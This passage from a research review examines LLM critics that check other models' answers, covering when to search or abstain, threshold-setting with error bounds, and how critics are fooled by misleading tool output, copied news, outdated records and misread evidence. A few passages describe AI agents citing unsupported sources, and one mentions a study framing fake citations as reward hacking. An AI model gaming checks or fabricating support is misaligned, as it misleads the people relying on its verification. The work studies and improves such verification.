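The answers improved on all five sets, by three points on average, although the critic was trained only on HotpotQA. But the trained critic missed more than four-fifths of the wrong answers, up from two-thirds before training. Out of 1,000 answers, 580 of them right, the untrained critic would flag about 139 wrong answers and 75 right ones, while the trained critic would flag about 74 wrong ones and 27 right ones. The answers improve because the trained critic's objections are more reliable and its critiques more useful, but it lets about 346 wrong answers pass instead of 281.

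The paper's figures on corrections seem inconsistent. On HotpotQA, the critic flagged 16.7% of the wrong answers, yet the answering model reportedly corrected 38.9% of them. That many corrections should have raised accuracy by far more than two points. The figures may come from different samples.

Xiao and colleagues argue that a missed error does less harm than a false alarm when the aim is to refine answers. This is reasonable for their system, where a missed error leaves the answer unchanged. The same critic would be a poor filter for training data or safeguard in medicine, where wrong answers cause harm if the critic misses them.

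A different set of rewards could suit those uses better. For example, if the penalty for accepting a wrong answer were 1.5 instead of 0.3, the expected reward for "correct" would be 0.7 − 2.2*p*. The critic would then maximize its expected reward by accepting an answer when *p* is below about 0.36, rejecting it when *p* is above 0.60, and responding "unsure" in between.

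## Deciding when to search and when to withhold a verdict

A critic that doubts its verdict can search for more evidence or abstain, which means giving no verdict and passing the case on, usually to a person. SAGE runs three rounds of search for every answer and always gives a verdict. This wastes searches on answers the critic could already judge, and forces a verdict even when the searches find nothing useful.

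### When searching does harm

Searching costs money and takes time, and it can lower accuracy. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured this in *To Call or Not to Call*, using answering models, not critics. Seven models did the same tasks twice, once without a search tool and once with a compulsory search. In one task, the models wrote a paragraph about each of 500 names and terms from real chat logs, and a language model scored each paragraph by the share of its claims that were correct.

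Search raised GPT-OSS-120B's average score from 0.61 to 0.76. But 48 of the 150 paragraphs that had scored at least 0.9 without search fell below 0.9 with it. One prompt asked about "Sky Blue". Without search, the model described the colour and scored 1. The search returned pages about Coventry City, an English football club nicknamed the Sky Blues, so the model wrote about football and scored 0.58.

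The 48 cases probably overstate the harm. The scoring model makes mistakes, so some of the top-scoring paragraphs got their scores partly by luck and would have scored lower on a second attempt anyway. A paragraph about a football club also contains dates and results that can be wrong, whereas few people would dispute that sky blue is a calming colour.

Luck of this kind should mostly cancel out when scores are averaged over a whole task, but some averages fell too. Requiring search lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score from 0.53 to 0.45 on questions people had asked ChatGPT, and GPT-5.5's from 0.65 to 0.57 on short factual questions. Letting the models choose whether to search avoided both losses, with scores of 0.57 and 0.66 respectively.

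It is hard to tell in advance which searches will help. Wu and colleagues trained small classifiers on models' internal activations. For most models, the classifiers were better than the model's own statements at predicting whether it needed help. They could not reliably predict whether a search would help, because that also depends on what the search returns. A critic has the same difficulty, which is a good reason to check its confidence again after a search.

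Repeated searching can also be wasteful. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tested a fact-checking system with a 9-billion-parameter model. When the system searched small collections that contained the evidence for each claim, a single search found all the evidence for 226 of 228 claims. Versions that could decide to search again used two to nine times as many model calls but were not consistently more accurate. When the system searched some 20 million Wikipedia passages or large web archives instead, accuracy with a single search fell by 17 to 29 points, and the extra searches did not make up the loss.

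### Two thresholds and an abstention

The researchers who built SAGE later designed a critic that searches only when it is unsure and abstains if it is still unsure afterwards. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, describe the procedure:

1. The critic reads the question and the answer and replies "True" or "False" from parametric knowledge. A program records the probability *p* that the critic gives to "True" and computes the entropy, *U* = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*).
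2. If *U* is at or below a first threshold, *t*₁, the verdict stands and no search takes place.
3. Otherwise, the program searches the web using the question and adds the top three results to the prompt. The critic judges again, which gives a new entropy.
4. If the new entropy is at or below a second threshold, *t*₂, the second verdict stands.
5. If not, the critic abstains.

Entropy measures how evenly the critic divides its probability between the two words. With natural logarithms, it is 0.69 when *p* is 0.5, 0.33 when *p* is 0.9 and 0.06 when *p* is 0.99. Low entropy means only that the critic is confident. Because the search query contains only the question, a mistake in the answer cannot affect what the search returns.

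### Setting the thresholds

The developer first sets a limit on the share of wrong verdicts, such as 20%, and collects labelled examples. For any pair of thresholds, a program can then count how many verdicts the critic would give on these examples (*m*) and how many of those would be wrong (*w*). The observed error rate, *w*/*m*, may be low by luck, so Badshah and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the true error rate instead.

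The 95% upper bound is the error rate *R* at which *w* or fewer errors in *m* verdicts would occur only 5% of the time:

Σ (*m* choose *k*) *R*^*k* (1 − *R*)^(*m* − *k*) = 0.05, summed over *k* from 0 to *w*.

With no errors, this becomes (1 − *R*)^*m* = 0.05, so *R* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*m*). For 100 verdicts without an error, *R* is 2.95%, which only supports the claim that the error rate is below about 3%. With 10 errors in 100 verdicts, the bound is about 16%, and with 100 errors in 1,000 it is about 12%.

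Among the pairs of thresholds whose bound is within the limit, the program picks the one with the highest coverage, which is the share of answers that receive a verdict. Badshah and colleagues prove that the bound holds for two thresholds as well as for one. Once the thresholds are fixed, the outcome for one answer does not depend on the others, so the errors still behave like independent draws with the same probability.

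### How much coverage search adds

Badshah and colleagues tested four small critics on 2,000 answers from each of four question sets. They set the thresholds on a random half of the answers and tested them on the other half, and repeated this 100 times. The table shows coverage at a 20% limit on the two hardest sets, first without search and then with it.

| Critic | NQ-Open, answers by Qwen3-8B | NQ-Open, answers by Llama-3.1-70B | HotpotQA, answers by Qwen3-8B | HotpotQA, answers by Llama-3.1-70B |
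|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1% → 14% | 7% → 32% | 0% → 14% | 9% → 34% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7% → 82% | 22% → 47% | 5% → 74% | 27% → 47% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14% → 81% | 12% → 51% | 35% → 86% | 24% → 53% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22% → 83% | 2% → 32% | 40% → 85% | 2% → 27% |

The average error rate on the test halves stayed at or below the limit in every configuration.

The jump in coverage from 7% to 82% is less surprising given the critic's accuracy on all the answers. Qwen3-8B judged 54% of its own NQ-Open answers correctly without search and 79% with it. Its error rate with search was 21%, so it had to withhold only a modest share of its verdicts to get below 20%. For the same reason, coverage with search is very sensitive to the error limit, rising from 2% at a 10% limit to 24% at 15%, 82% at 20% and 100% at 25%.

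A 20% limit allows one wrong verdict in five, which is too many for most uses, but at a 5% limit no critic judged more than 2% of the answers on either of these sets. The other two sets were easier. On TriviaQA, Qwen3-14B could judge 87% of Qwen3-8B's answers within the 20% limit without searching.

Three of the four critics had much lower coverage on the larger, 70-billion-parameter model's answers. Search also helped less on these answers, with Qwen3-8B reaching only 71% accuracy on those from NQ-Open. This fits the earlier finding that stronger models' mistakes are harder to catch.

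When Qwen3-8B was both critic and answering model, search raised the critic's uncertainty in 14% of cases on PopQA and 29% on HotpotQA. Badshah and colleagues attribute this to only partly relevant or conflicting search results. The second threshold can turn such cases into abstentions. But higher uncertainty is sometimes an improvement, because evidence against a confident wrong verdict should make the critic less sure of it.

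### How much of the gain comes from evidence

The prompt for the second verdict adds search results, but it also differs from the first prompt in other ways. To isolate the effect of the evidence, Badshah and colleagues also ran the second prompt with the space for results left empty. On HotpotQA at a 20% limit, Qwen3-8B covered 5% of its own answers with the first prompt alone, 57% with the empty second prompt added, and 74% with real search results. At a 10% limit, it covered slightly more with the empty prompt (9%) than with search results (4%).

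This control reached more than 7% on HotpotQA, although Badshah and colleagues write that no version without evidence did. Their claim is true of the other two controls. Most of the gain at the 20% limit therefore came from the change of prompt, possibly because the only worked example in the first prompt has a correct answer, which may encourage the critic to accept answers. The second prompt has no example and tells the critic to choose "False" if the results contradict the answer. In the comparison with the ArenaHard prompt, too, part of the benefit credited to search was available without it.

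In one version, Badshah and colleagues replaced entropy as the measure of confidence with a prediction of whether the critic's verdict was right, which they trained a small set of added weights to make. On HotpotQA, this raised coverage at a 10% limit from 4% to 44%. Training a critic to recognise its own errors may therefore reduce abstentions more than searching with a poor measure of confidence does.

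Search results change over time, so thresholds set on old results could fail on new ones. Badshah and colleagues repeated the TriviaQA and HotpotQA searches about three months later. On average, 47% of all the pages found for a TriviaQA question appeared in both searches, compared with 40% for a HotpotQA question. With the old thresholds, the average error rate stayed below every limit tested, and coverage on HotpotQA at the 20% limit fell only from 74% to 72%. This is reassuring, but it covers only one critic. A new critic or answering model would still need new thresholds.

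### What the guarantee does not cover

The limit applies to both kinds of wrong verdict together, so a critic can meet it even when its false agreement rate is very high. For example, if 85% of the answers are right, a critic that accepts every answer gives wrong verdicts on 15% of them. It meets a 20% limit with a false agreement rate of 100%.

The same formula could be used to limit false agreement directly, with *m* as the number of wrong answers among the labelled examples and *w* as the number of these that the critic accepts. If a critic is tested on 300 wrong answers, it can accept at most 8 of them for the test to show with 95% confidence that its false agreement rate is below 5%. This takes more labelling, because only wrong answers count towards the 300.

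The guarantee also holds only for thresholds chosen without looking at the labelled examples, but the program tries up to a million pairs of thresholds on those examples, and some will look good by chance. Badshah and colleagues therefore report a strict correction, which divides the permitted 5% chance of failure by the number of pairs. For Qwen3-8B at the 20% limit, the correction cuts coverage from 82% to 5% on NQ-Open and from 74% to 30% on HotpotQA, but hardly changes coverage on the two easier datasets.

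They argue that this correction is far too strict because neighbouring pairs select almost the same answers, and the error rates on the test halves support this argument. But those rates are averages over 100 splits, and the error rate could average 18% while still exceeding 20% on a few splits. The developer could avoid the problem by choosing the thresholds on one part of the labelled data and computing the bound on another, though this would leave less data for each step.

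Another language model, Qwen2.5-7B, produced the labels in the main results by comparing each answer with reference answers, so the guarantee is strictly about disagreement with that model. When Badshah and colleagues instead counted an answer as right only if it matched a reference exactly, Qwen3-14B's coverage on NQ-Open at the 20% limit fell from 81% to 11%. Exact matching is too strict, but only human labels could show how accurate Qwen2.5-7B's labels are.

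When the critic shares the answering model's mistake, it may be confident enough to pass the first threshold without a search. Qwen3-8B answered that Steve Carell voices the surfer Jack Kahuna Laguna in *SpongeBob SquarePants*. Qwen3-14B accepted this from its own knowledge, calling it a well-documented fact, but rejected it after seeing search results that named Johnny Depp. In normal use, the critic searches only if the entropy of its first verdict is above the threshold. The guarantee allows such errors if there are few enough overall, so a developer who is worried about shared mistakes should also run searches on a random sample of the confident cases.

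### Missed searches and unnecessary abstentions

Thresholds can also apply to parts of an answer. *Uncertainty-Aware Web-Conditioned Scientific Fact-Checking* (Vinod and Erk, 2026) describes a system in which a small critic scores each atomic claim from 0 to 1 for how well a supplied document supports it. The system treats a claim as supported at 0.80 or above and as refuted at 0.25 or below. Only the claims in between trigger a web search, which is mostly restricted to medical sources such as PubMed. If the web evidence conflicts with the document, the system abstains. On 300 biomedical claims, its F1 was 66.7% with search and 62.0% without.

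This design probably skips some searches it needs. A low score means that the document does not support the claim, but the document may not mention the claim at all. The system would then treat the claim as refuted without searching, even though a search would be most useful in that case.

A critic may also abstain when it already has the evidence. In the tests with small collections, the system that Pavlíček and colleagues studied answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the evidence settled. For 33 of them, the critic had all the evidence in its prompt. The critic itself abstained on 15 of these 33. On the other 18, it gave a verdict, but automatic rules replaced it with an abstention because the rest of the reply did not support the verdict.

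One of these claims was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to their country's prosperity. The critic found a passage that contradicts the claim and concluded in its reasoning that the claim was false, but entered "supported" as its verdict. One rule requires a "supported" verdict to rest on at least one passage the critic has marked as supporting. The critic had marked none, so the program changed the verdict to "not enough information".

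Pavlíček and colleagues count this as an error, but the rule also prevented a false agreement. On AVeriTeC, the rules lowered accuracy by six points, to 65.0%. Abstaining on a claim that the evidence settles lowers accuracy as much as a wrong verdict does, so this figure does not show whether the rules are worth having. They may well be worth having for a critic whose main purpose is to avoid false agreement.

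### Training a critic to say when to stop

*Knowing You Don't Know* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trains a separate critic to decide whether an answering system has gathered enough information, instead of applying a threshold to a critic's existing confidence. After each search, the answering model writes an answer with its reasons, and the critic accepts or rejects it. If the critic rejects it, the system searches again, up to a maximum number of rounds.

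The system produces the critic's training examples by answering questions with known answers, first without searching and then again after each search. An attempt gets the label "accept" if its answer is right and "reject" if it is wrong, and the critic learns from these labels by supervised fine-tuning. Nobody has to mark which documents were needed, and the examples contain the mistakes that this particular system makes. However, the critic may need retraining if the answering model or search engine changes.

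With GPT-4 as the answering model and a critic of about 3 billion parameters, the system gave exactly the right answer to 39.8% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 35.7% for GPT-4 with a single search. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, another set whose questions require several facts, the figures were 46.1% and 28.7%. As a critic, GPT-4 did about as well as a smaller trained critic on simple questions but much worse on these two sets. Yang and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 accepted too many wrong answers, but they do not report its error rates.

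The labels record whether the answer was right, which differs slightly from whether the system had enough information to answer. A lucky guess is labelled "accept", so the critic can learn to accept unsupported answers that sound right. The critic also rejects some right answers, which may trigger further searches that make the system's answer worse. In a test on 500 HotpotQA questions, the system with the smaller critic answered about 30% correctly, while a perfect critic would have raised this to 47%. Better decisions about when to stop could therefore improve accuracy substantially without changing the answering model or the search engine.

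### Passing the critic's signals to an agent

*CALVERT* (Vinod, Ding and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) leaves the decision to the answering model, an agent that chooses its own next step. It can commit to its answer, search, rewrite the answer from the evidence it has, or split the question into smaller ones. Before each choice, its prompt shows confidence scores, which estimate how likely its answer is to be right, and grounding scores from a separate critic, which measure how well the retrieved passages support the answer. The prompt sets no thresholds for these scores.

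Confidence and grounding scores cover different failures. A confident agent may be right or mistaken, and only the grounding scores can show that nothing supports its answer. Poor grounding may mean that the evidence is missing or that it contradicts the answer. On 2WikiMultihopQA, Qwen3-32B's F1, measured here as word overlap with the reference answer, rose from 66.0 without scores to 69.7 with both kinds. With only one kind, F1 fell to 60.4 for grounding and 39.2 for confidence, because the agent kept rewriting answers and splitting questions until it ran out of steps.

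Across four question sets and two models, the scores clearly improved F1 in two of eight comparisons, both with Qwen3-32B. They clearly lowered it in one, by 2.7 points for Mistral-24B on HotpotQA, and the other five differences were small enough to be due to chance. The scores also made the smaller Qwen3-8B perform worse when it had not been trained to use them.

This changed after reinforcement learning with GRPO on HotpotQA questions. Qwen3-8B's F1 was then 45.6 with the scores and 39.7 without them, compared with 38.6 for the untrained model without scores. The reward subtracted a small penalty for each step and an additional one for searching, which encouraged the agent to stop once it had enough evidence.

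Taking fewer steps does not necessarily reduce total computation, because calculating the scores takes extra work. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the untrained Qwen3-32B took almost two fewer steps per question with the scores, but the whole system used about two and a half times as much computation.

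## Errors that remain when the critic has evidence

A critic that searches well can still accept a wrong answer. Its search results may lack the decisive fact, or a page may cover the right topic without supporting the answer. Several pages may repeat the same mistake, and some may be out of date. The critic can also misread good evidence, which Badshah and colleagues blamed for about a third of SAGE's remaining errors. These problems need different remedies, and researchers have tested some better than others.

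### Missing evidence

A search may find nothing useful about a very recent event, a person few pages mention, or a fact in a private or unpublished record. The critic should then withhold its verdict. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, tested whether critics do this. For each of 300 real-world claims, they removed the relevant evidence and left only passages that fact-checkers had written for other claims. A critic with 9 billion parameters still gave a verdict on 43 claims (14%), and one with 27 billion gave a verdict on 21 (7%).

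Few of these verdicts can have been false agreements, because the critics called only 11 of the 43 claims and 7 of the 21 "supported" and refuted the rest. Most verdicts also matched the fact-checkers' (27 of 43 and 17 of 21), perhaps because the models had learned the facts in training or some of the passages happened to be relevant.

The larger critic was more cautious, and even with the right evidence it accepted only 44 of 105 true claims, while the smaller one accepted 72. For example, one claim named two men who had thrown bacon at a mosque and received eight months in jail. A passage reported the crime and the sentences, but the larger critic did not give a verdict because the passage did not name the men.

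Critics that check AI agents may also lack a record of what the agent did. *MultiVerse* (2026) tests agents that carry out tasks with software tools. A review of a sample of the critic's verdicts found ten false acceptances and two false rejections. In some of the false acceptances, the critic judged claims without the execution records needed to check them.

More searching doesn't help if the critic can't reach the missing fact. Abstaining can help, but only if the critic detects that the fact is missing, and badly worded tool output can hide the gap.

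### Tool output that hides what is missing

Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, studied an AI research assistant for a digitised historical archive, in use at the Pilsudski Institute in New York. When the assistant searched for documents from 1920, the tool returned 20 of the archive's 4,772 matches, and its output began "Found 20 document(s)". The assistant could not see the database, so it had no way of knowing about the other 4,752, and neither would a critic reading the same output.

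The tools had four faults of this kind:

- Scope: a search covered only the first million characters of a document, but the output called it a search of the full text.
- Completeness: the number of results returned looked like the total number of matches.
- Uncertainty: a page number that the tool had estimated looked exact.
- Provenance: documents and page scans had separate numbering systems, and the output did not show which system a number belonged to.

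Jeffries built 40 test cases, ten for each fault. Each case had two versions of the tool output, one with the misleading wording and one that gave the same result with the missing details added. Jeffries also wrote one false answer per case, such as a claim that the archive contains exactly 20 documents from 1920. Three critics judged each false answer with each version of the output, which gave 240 verdicts. The middle columns of the table show how many of these false answers the critics accepted.

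| Fault | Same false answer, misleading output | Same false answer, clear output | Agents' own answers, misleading output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 229 of 240 (95%) |
| Completeness | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 136 of 148 (92%) |
| Uncertainty | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 220 of 240 (92%) |
| Provenance | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 120 of 240 (50%) |

Across all four faults, clear tool output reduced the false agreement rate from 90% to 12%. Only the tool output differed between the two conditions, so it must have caused the change.

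The last column comes from a second measurement, on answers that agents wrote. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered questions using the misleading output, and critics from the other two companies accepted 81% of the answers that contained unsupported claims. This measurement has no matching figure for clear output, because the agents wrote different answers when given clear output. The share of answers with an unsupported claim then fell from 100% to 8% for scope, from 62% to 0% for completeness and from 100% to 20% for uncertainty, but only from 100% to 94% for provenance.

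The critics' task was to decide whether the tool output supported the answer. If the output reads "Found 20 document(s)", it is reasonable to accept that there are 20, so the fault lay more in the evidence than in the critics. A control experiment with 46 of the agents' false answers on scope and completeness supports this view:

| Question to the critic | Tool output only | Missing facts added |
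|---|---|---|
| Is the answer supported? | 96% accepted | 61% accepted |
| Is the answer correct? | 98% accepted | 0% accepted |

The critics caught every error once they had the facts and a question that required them to use those facts. Changing the question alone made no useful difference.

Jeffries chose the cases from known faults in a single system, so the rates do not show how often such faults occur elsewhere. The clear versions also included some instructions, such as not to tell the user that a word is absent from a document, and these may account for part of the improvement.

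Rewriting the output is therefore a tested remedy for three of the four faults. Jeffries looked for outputs that need rewriting by having coding agents compare what each tool's code did with the text the tool produced. The agents found similar faults in two popular open-source agent systems, OpenClaw and Hermes, and OpenClaw's maintainers adopted a fix.

### Relevant passages that do not support the claim

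AI research assistants often cite pages that do not support their claims. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a test with 100 research tasks in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. A critic that reads the cited page should catch the inaccurate citations, but it may accept a page just because it is about the right subject.

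Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, tested critics on real citations from court opinions and legal briefs. The critics read a legal argument and the text it cited, then decided whether the text supported the argument. To create wrong citations, Verma either substituted a different case or changed only the page number. For example, after a page change, a statement that the law requires notice might cite the right case but a page that discusses remedies.

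The 14 model configurations caught 93–100% of citations to an unrelated case, but only 37–61% of wrong page numbers in court opinions and 52–83% of those in briefs. The table shows error rates for some of these critics, with false agreement measured on the wrong page numbers.

| Critic | Opinions: false agreement | Opinions: false rejection | Briefs: false agreement | Briefs: false rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
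| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.5% | 4.1% | 46.0% | 5.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.5% | 15.6% | 36.0% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 40.2% | 13.1% | 18.0% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.7% | 11.0% | 17.3% | 11.9% |
| GPT-4o | 39.4% | 34.9% | 20.4% | 50.8% |

GPT-4o's false agreement is fairly low partly because it tends to reject citations, correct or not. Reasoning, by contrast, sharply reduced GPT-5.4's false agreement without increasing its false rejection. The false agreement rates may be somewhat too high, because a different page of the same case can support the same point. Legal analysts agreed with Verma's labels on 84–88% of a small sample.

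Verma also tested a prompt that instructed critics to check that the cited page itself supports the claim. With this prompt, critics caught 10 to 28 percentage points more of the wrong page numbers in opinions and 7 to 36 points more in briefs, but they rejected more valid citations.

Critics can also treat evidence as decisive when it is insufficient. In *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026), four recent models judged 35 claims that fact-checkers had labelled as having too little evidence. Each model still gave a firm verdict on between 9% and 29% of them. Some of these verdicts were refutations, so the false agreement rate is lower.

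The amount of unsupported material a critic flags depends heavily on its strictness. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, ran five critics on the same AI-written answers about scientific literature. The share of citations they flagged as unsupported ranged from about 3% to 18%, mostly because the stricter critics rejected good citations. On claims with human labels, the most lenient critic had a false agreement rate of 46% and a false rejection rate of 10%, compared with 3% and 75% for the strictest.

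Goo and colleagues' remedy is to set the pass mark using unsupported citations that people have labelled. The critic gives each citation a score for how well the passage supports the claim. If there are *n* labelled unsupported citations and the developer will tolerate missing a share α of such citations, the pass mark is the *k*-th lowest of their scores, where

*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

rounded up to a whole number. With 99 labelled citations and α = 0.1, *k* is 90. The system flags every citation that scores at or below the 90th-lowest score. If a new unsupported citation is like the labelled ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the system flags it at least 90% of the time.

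This limits false agreement directly, whereas the thresholds in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* limit all wrong verdicts together. It does not limit how many good citations the system flags. The guarantee held on labelled citations that Goo and colleagues had set aside, but it can fail in a new field where unsupported citations are harder to spot, so developers need new labels for each field.

### Several sources with one mistake

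Three pages that agree are good evidence only if their authors established the fact independently. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) found that 18.9% of a sample of 200,000 English news articles were near-copies of an article from another outlet. Most of the copying came from news agencies, newspapers with the same owner, and syndication.

They then tested how copies affect critics, using 80 false claims about invented people. Because the people were invented, the critics had only the news reports to go on. The table shows the share of false claims the critics accepted.

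| Critic | One report | Three identical reports from different outlets | Three identical reports with a note that they share one source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| Phi-4 | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

Copies strongly influenced the two small critics, and the note did not help them. Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted claims on the strength of a single report. Gemini 2.5 Pro also accepted most claims from one report when there was no note, but with the note it rejected every claim, including true ones. It seems to have treated the note as a warning about the claim. Naming Reuters, the Associated Press and the BBC as the outlets did not raise acceptance for any critic, so no critic gave well-known sources extra weight.

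Removing the copies before the critic reads the evidence worked better. Metales and colleagues inserted claims into a stream of 15,084 real articles and showed the critic only one report from each group of copies. Phi-4 accepted 57–67% of the false claims when it saw every report, but with this filtering it accepted 9% when the repeats were copies and 14% when a language model had reworded them. Its acceptance of true claims fell by only 2.4 points. Llama 3.2 improved by a similar amount, but its acceptance of true claims fell by 10 points. The method recognised only 17% of articles that journalists had based on a shared source, because journalists usually add names and figures of their own.

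AI-written pages create a related problem because the answering model, or one that makes similar mistakes, may have written them. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. A detection program classified about 16% of the cited sources as AI-generated. The program may make mistakes, and an AI-written page is not necessarily wrong.

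Search can amplify the share of AI-written pages. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, collected ten web pages for each of 1,000 questions and gradually added AI-written articles based on them. When these articles made up 67% of the collection, they filled about 80% of the top ten results. Answer accuracy barely changed, because the AI-written articles were right more often than the original pages (67% against 52%). Answers can therefore stay accurate while their sources become less independent, since twenty articles that a model wrote from the same ten pages add little new evidence.

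None of this measures false agreement by a critic, but other results suggest how it could arise. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models adopt an error from an outside source more often when it matches a wrong answer they already find plausible. If a page contains a misconception the critic shares, the critic is likely to accept it, and the page will look like outside confirmation.

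A second retrieval method could bring in more varied sources. Yu and colleagues compared a word-matching ranker with a language-model ranker, and both filled the results with AI-written articles. The choice of ranker mattered more for deliberately misleading pages, which made up 19% of the top results with the word-matching ranker and about 0.1% with the language-model ranker. Nobody in these studies tested whether combining two retrievers reduces a critic's false agreements.

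### Outdated sources

A document can fully support an answer but now be wrong because a newer one has replaced it. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested whether critics notice this in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* They used 48 replacements among the RFCs, the numbered documents that define internet standards. A typical question asked which document specified a certain standard on a given date, and the wrong answer cited one that had already been replaced.

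The critics saw the titles, dates and summaries of both documents and, in some conditions, an entry from a record of replacements. When the entry was correct, they caught nearly every wrong answer. Shah and colleagues then removed half the replacements from the record, so it listed 24 replaced documents as still in force. The table shows how many of the 24 wrong answers about these documents each critic caught.

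| Critic | Documents only | Documents and incomplete record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

The extra evidence made every critic worse, because they relied on the record over the documents they were given. Changing the entry to "no replacement recorded", which was true, did not help. Presenting the entry as an unverified note, or warning that the record was incomplete, let every critic except Gemma catch most of the errors it had started to miss. Either change also brought back false alarms about documents that a newer document had updated but not replaced.

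Adding dates to the evidence is a simpler remedy, but it seems weak. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) tested question-answering models, not critics, on 50 cases in which newer guidance had reversed older guidance. The models mostly used the old evidence the same way whether or not it was obsolete by the date of the question. With an explicit statement of when the evidence stopped applying, a 72-billion-parameter model correctly changed how it used the evidence in all 50 cases. Smaller models improved less. A critic would need the same explicit statements, which someone can add only if they know the document is obsolete.

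### Sound evidence that the critic misreads

The provenance cases in *Who Verifies the Tools?* show critics misreading clear evidence. A user asked for the number of a page scan, but the tool output contained only a document number. Even when a label marked it as a document number, critics accepted 14 of 30 false answers that presented it as a scan number. Jeffries recommends having software reject a number of the wrong type, but did not test this.

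Critics may also notice that the evidence conflicts and then ignore the conflict. Xu gave critics claims that fact-checkers had labelled as having conflicting evidence, and allowed "conflicting" as a verdict. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a lack of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. A panel of three critics judged the claim refuted, with an average confidence of 0.96.

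On 150 such claims, four recent models gave a one-sided verdict 21% to 48% of the time. Xu then asked them in a fresh query whether the evidence pointed both ways. GPT-5.6 Terra recognised the conflict for 29 of its 44 one-sided verdicts, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so for 28 of its 45. Both quoted passages from each side. Failure to see the conflict therefore explains only a minority of these two models' one-sided verdicts. The check was too unreliable on the other two models to support a conclusion.

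In Xu's tests, detailed instructions with worked examples lowered the rate of one-sided verdicts from the 59–64% seen with a plain prompt. Letting any one critic's "conflicting" vote block a one-sided verdict then reduced the panel's rate from 19% to 10%, but it also lowered the panel's accuracy on claims with one-sided evidence from 78% to 67%. Xu could not complete an independent check of the "conflicting" labels, so some of the supposed errors may be reasonable verdicts.

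Checking quotations is another common remedy. Pavlíček and colleagues had models propose quotations for or against each claim, and a program confirmed that each quotation appeared in the evidence. Another model then judged what the quotation established, without being told what it was meant to show. Replacing the 9-billion-parameter critic's verdicts with the procedure's, wherever it reached one, raised the number correct from 186 to 195 out of 300. Taking the majority of five verdicts from the same critic gave 196 with a similar amount of computation.

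Between 19% and 23% of the procedure's verdicts were wrong, depending on which models filled the roles, even though every quotation was genuine. In the test without relevant evidence, the procedure was given the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. It refuted the claim by quoting a passage about "a prank website called React 365" from an unrelated story. Checking that the quotation existed did not prevent this groundless refutation, and it would not prevent a groundless acceptance either.

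Human reviewers can catch such mistakes, but they have biases too. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues argue in *Confirmation Bias* that these biases can cause systematic errors when people check models more capable than themselves. A reviewer who sees the critic's verdict first may look mainly for reasons to agree with it. Having the reviewer judge the evidence before seeing the verdict would reduce that risk, but these studies did not test this as a way to correct critics.

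### Claims that no search can settle

Retrieval cannot confirm some claims. Suppose an answer states that a central bank raised interest rates in March, that it was right to do so, and that inflation will fall next year. A search can settle the first claim. The second depends partly on how much weight one gives to unemployment and inflation, and the third is about the future. Evidence, such as what happened after earlier rises, can inform both claims but cannot settle them.

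Fact-checking systems often leave out such claims. *TEMPO* (2026), for example, instructs its claim extractor to exclude predictions, judgements and speculation. This is sensible, but a score based on the remaining claims can mislead. The answer about the central bank would score 100% if the rate rise was real, even with a baseless forecast. A critic should therefore report which claims it did not check.

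New reasoning is difficult to check by retrieval because a correct proof or analysis may contain a step that nobody has published. In ProofCouncil's accepted but faulty proof, a search could show that the cited papers did not support an assertion, but it could not show whether the assertion was true. *Theorist Toolbox* adds that a checker's failure to refute an argument shows only that the attempts it made did not work. Calculations and formal proof checkers can help, but a false claim may pass a numerical test that uses only one set of random numbers.

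Contested facts can remain unresolved even when the critic has all the relevant evidence. In Xu's conflicting cases, the critic gave one-sided verdicts after reading both sides, so more searching would not fix them. The critic should describe the disagreement instead.

### Should language models verify language models at all?

These failures support a general argument against using one language model to verify another. The second model may misread a source or share the first model's mistakes, so agreement between them is not verification. Ordinary software can answer many of the questions exactly, such as whether a cited document exists, whether a quotation appears in it, or whether its date falls within a required period. On this view, software should handle those questions and record each check, and the model should judge only whether a passage supports a claim. If evidence is missing or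 conflicting, the system should return "unresolved" instead of accepting the answer, and people should make the decisions with serious consequences.

Exact checks are useful, but they settle less than one might hope. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), an automatic citation check agreed with human labels on only 46% of a sample. The check could not distinguish an invented work from a real one missing from its databases, or judge whether a real work supported the claim. The researchers had a language model with web search review the 31,980 citations that the check had called fabricated or unverifiable. They accepted its "real" verdicts without review, which had worked on earlier data but failed on these citations.

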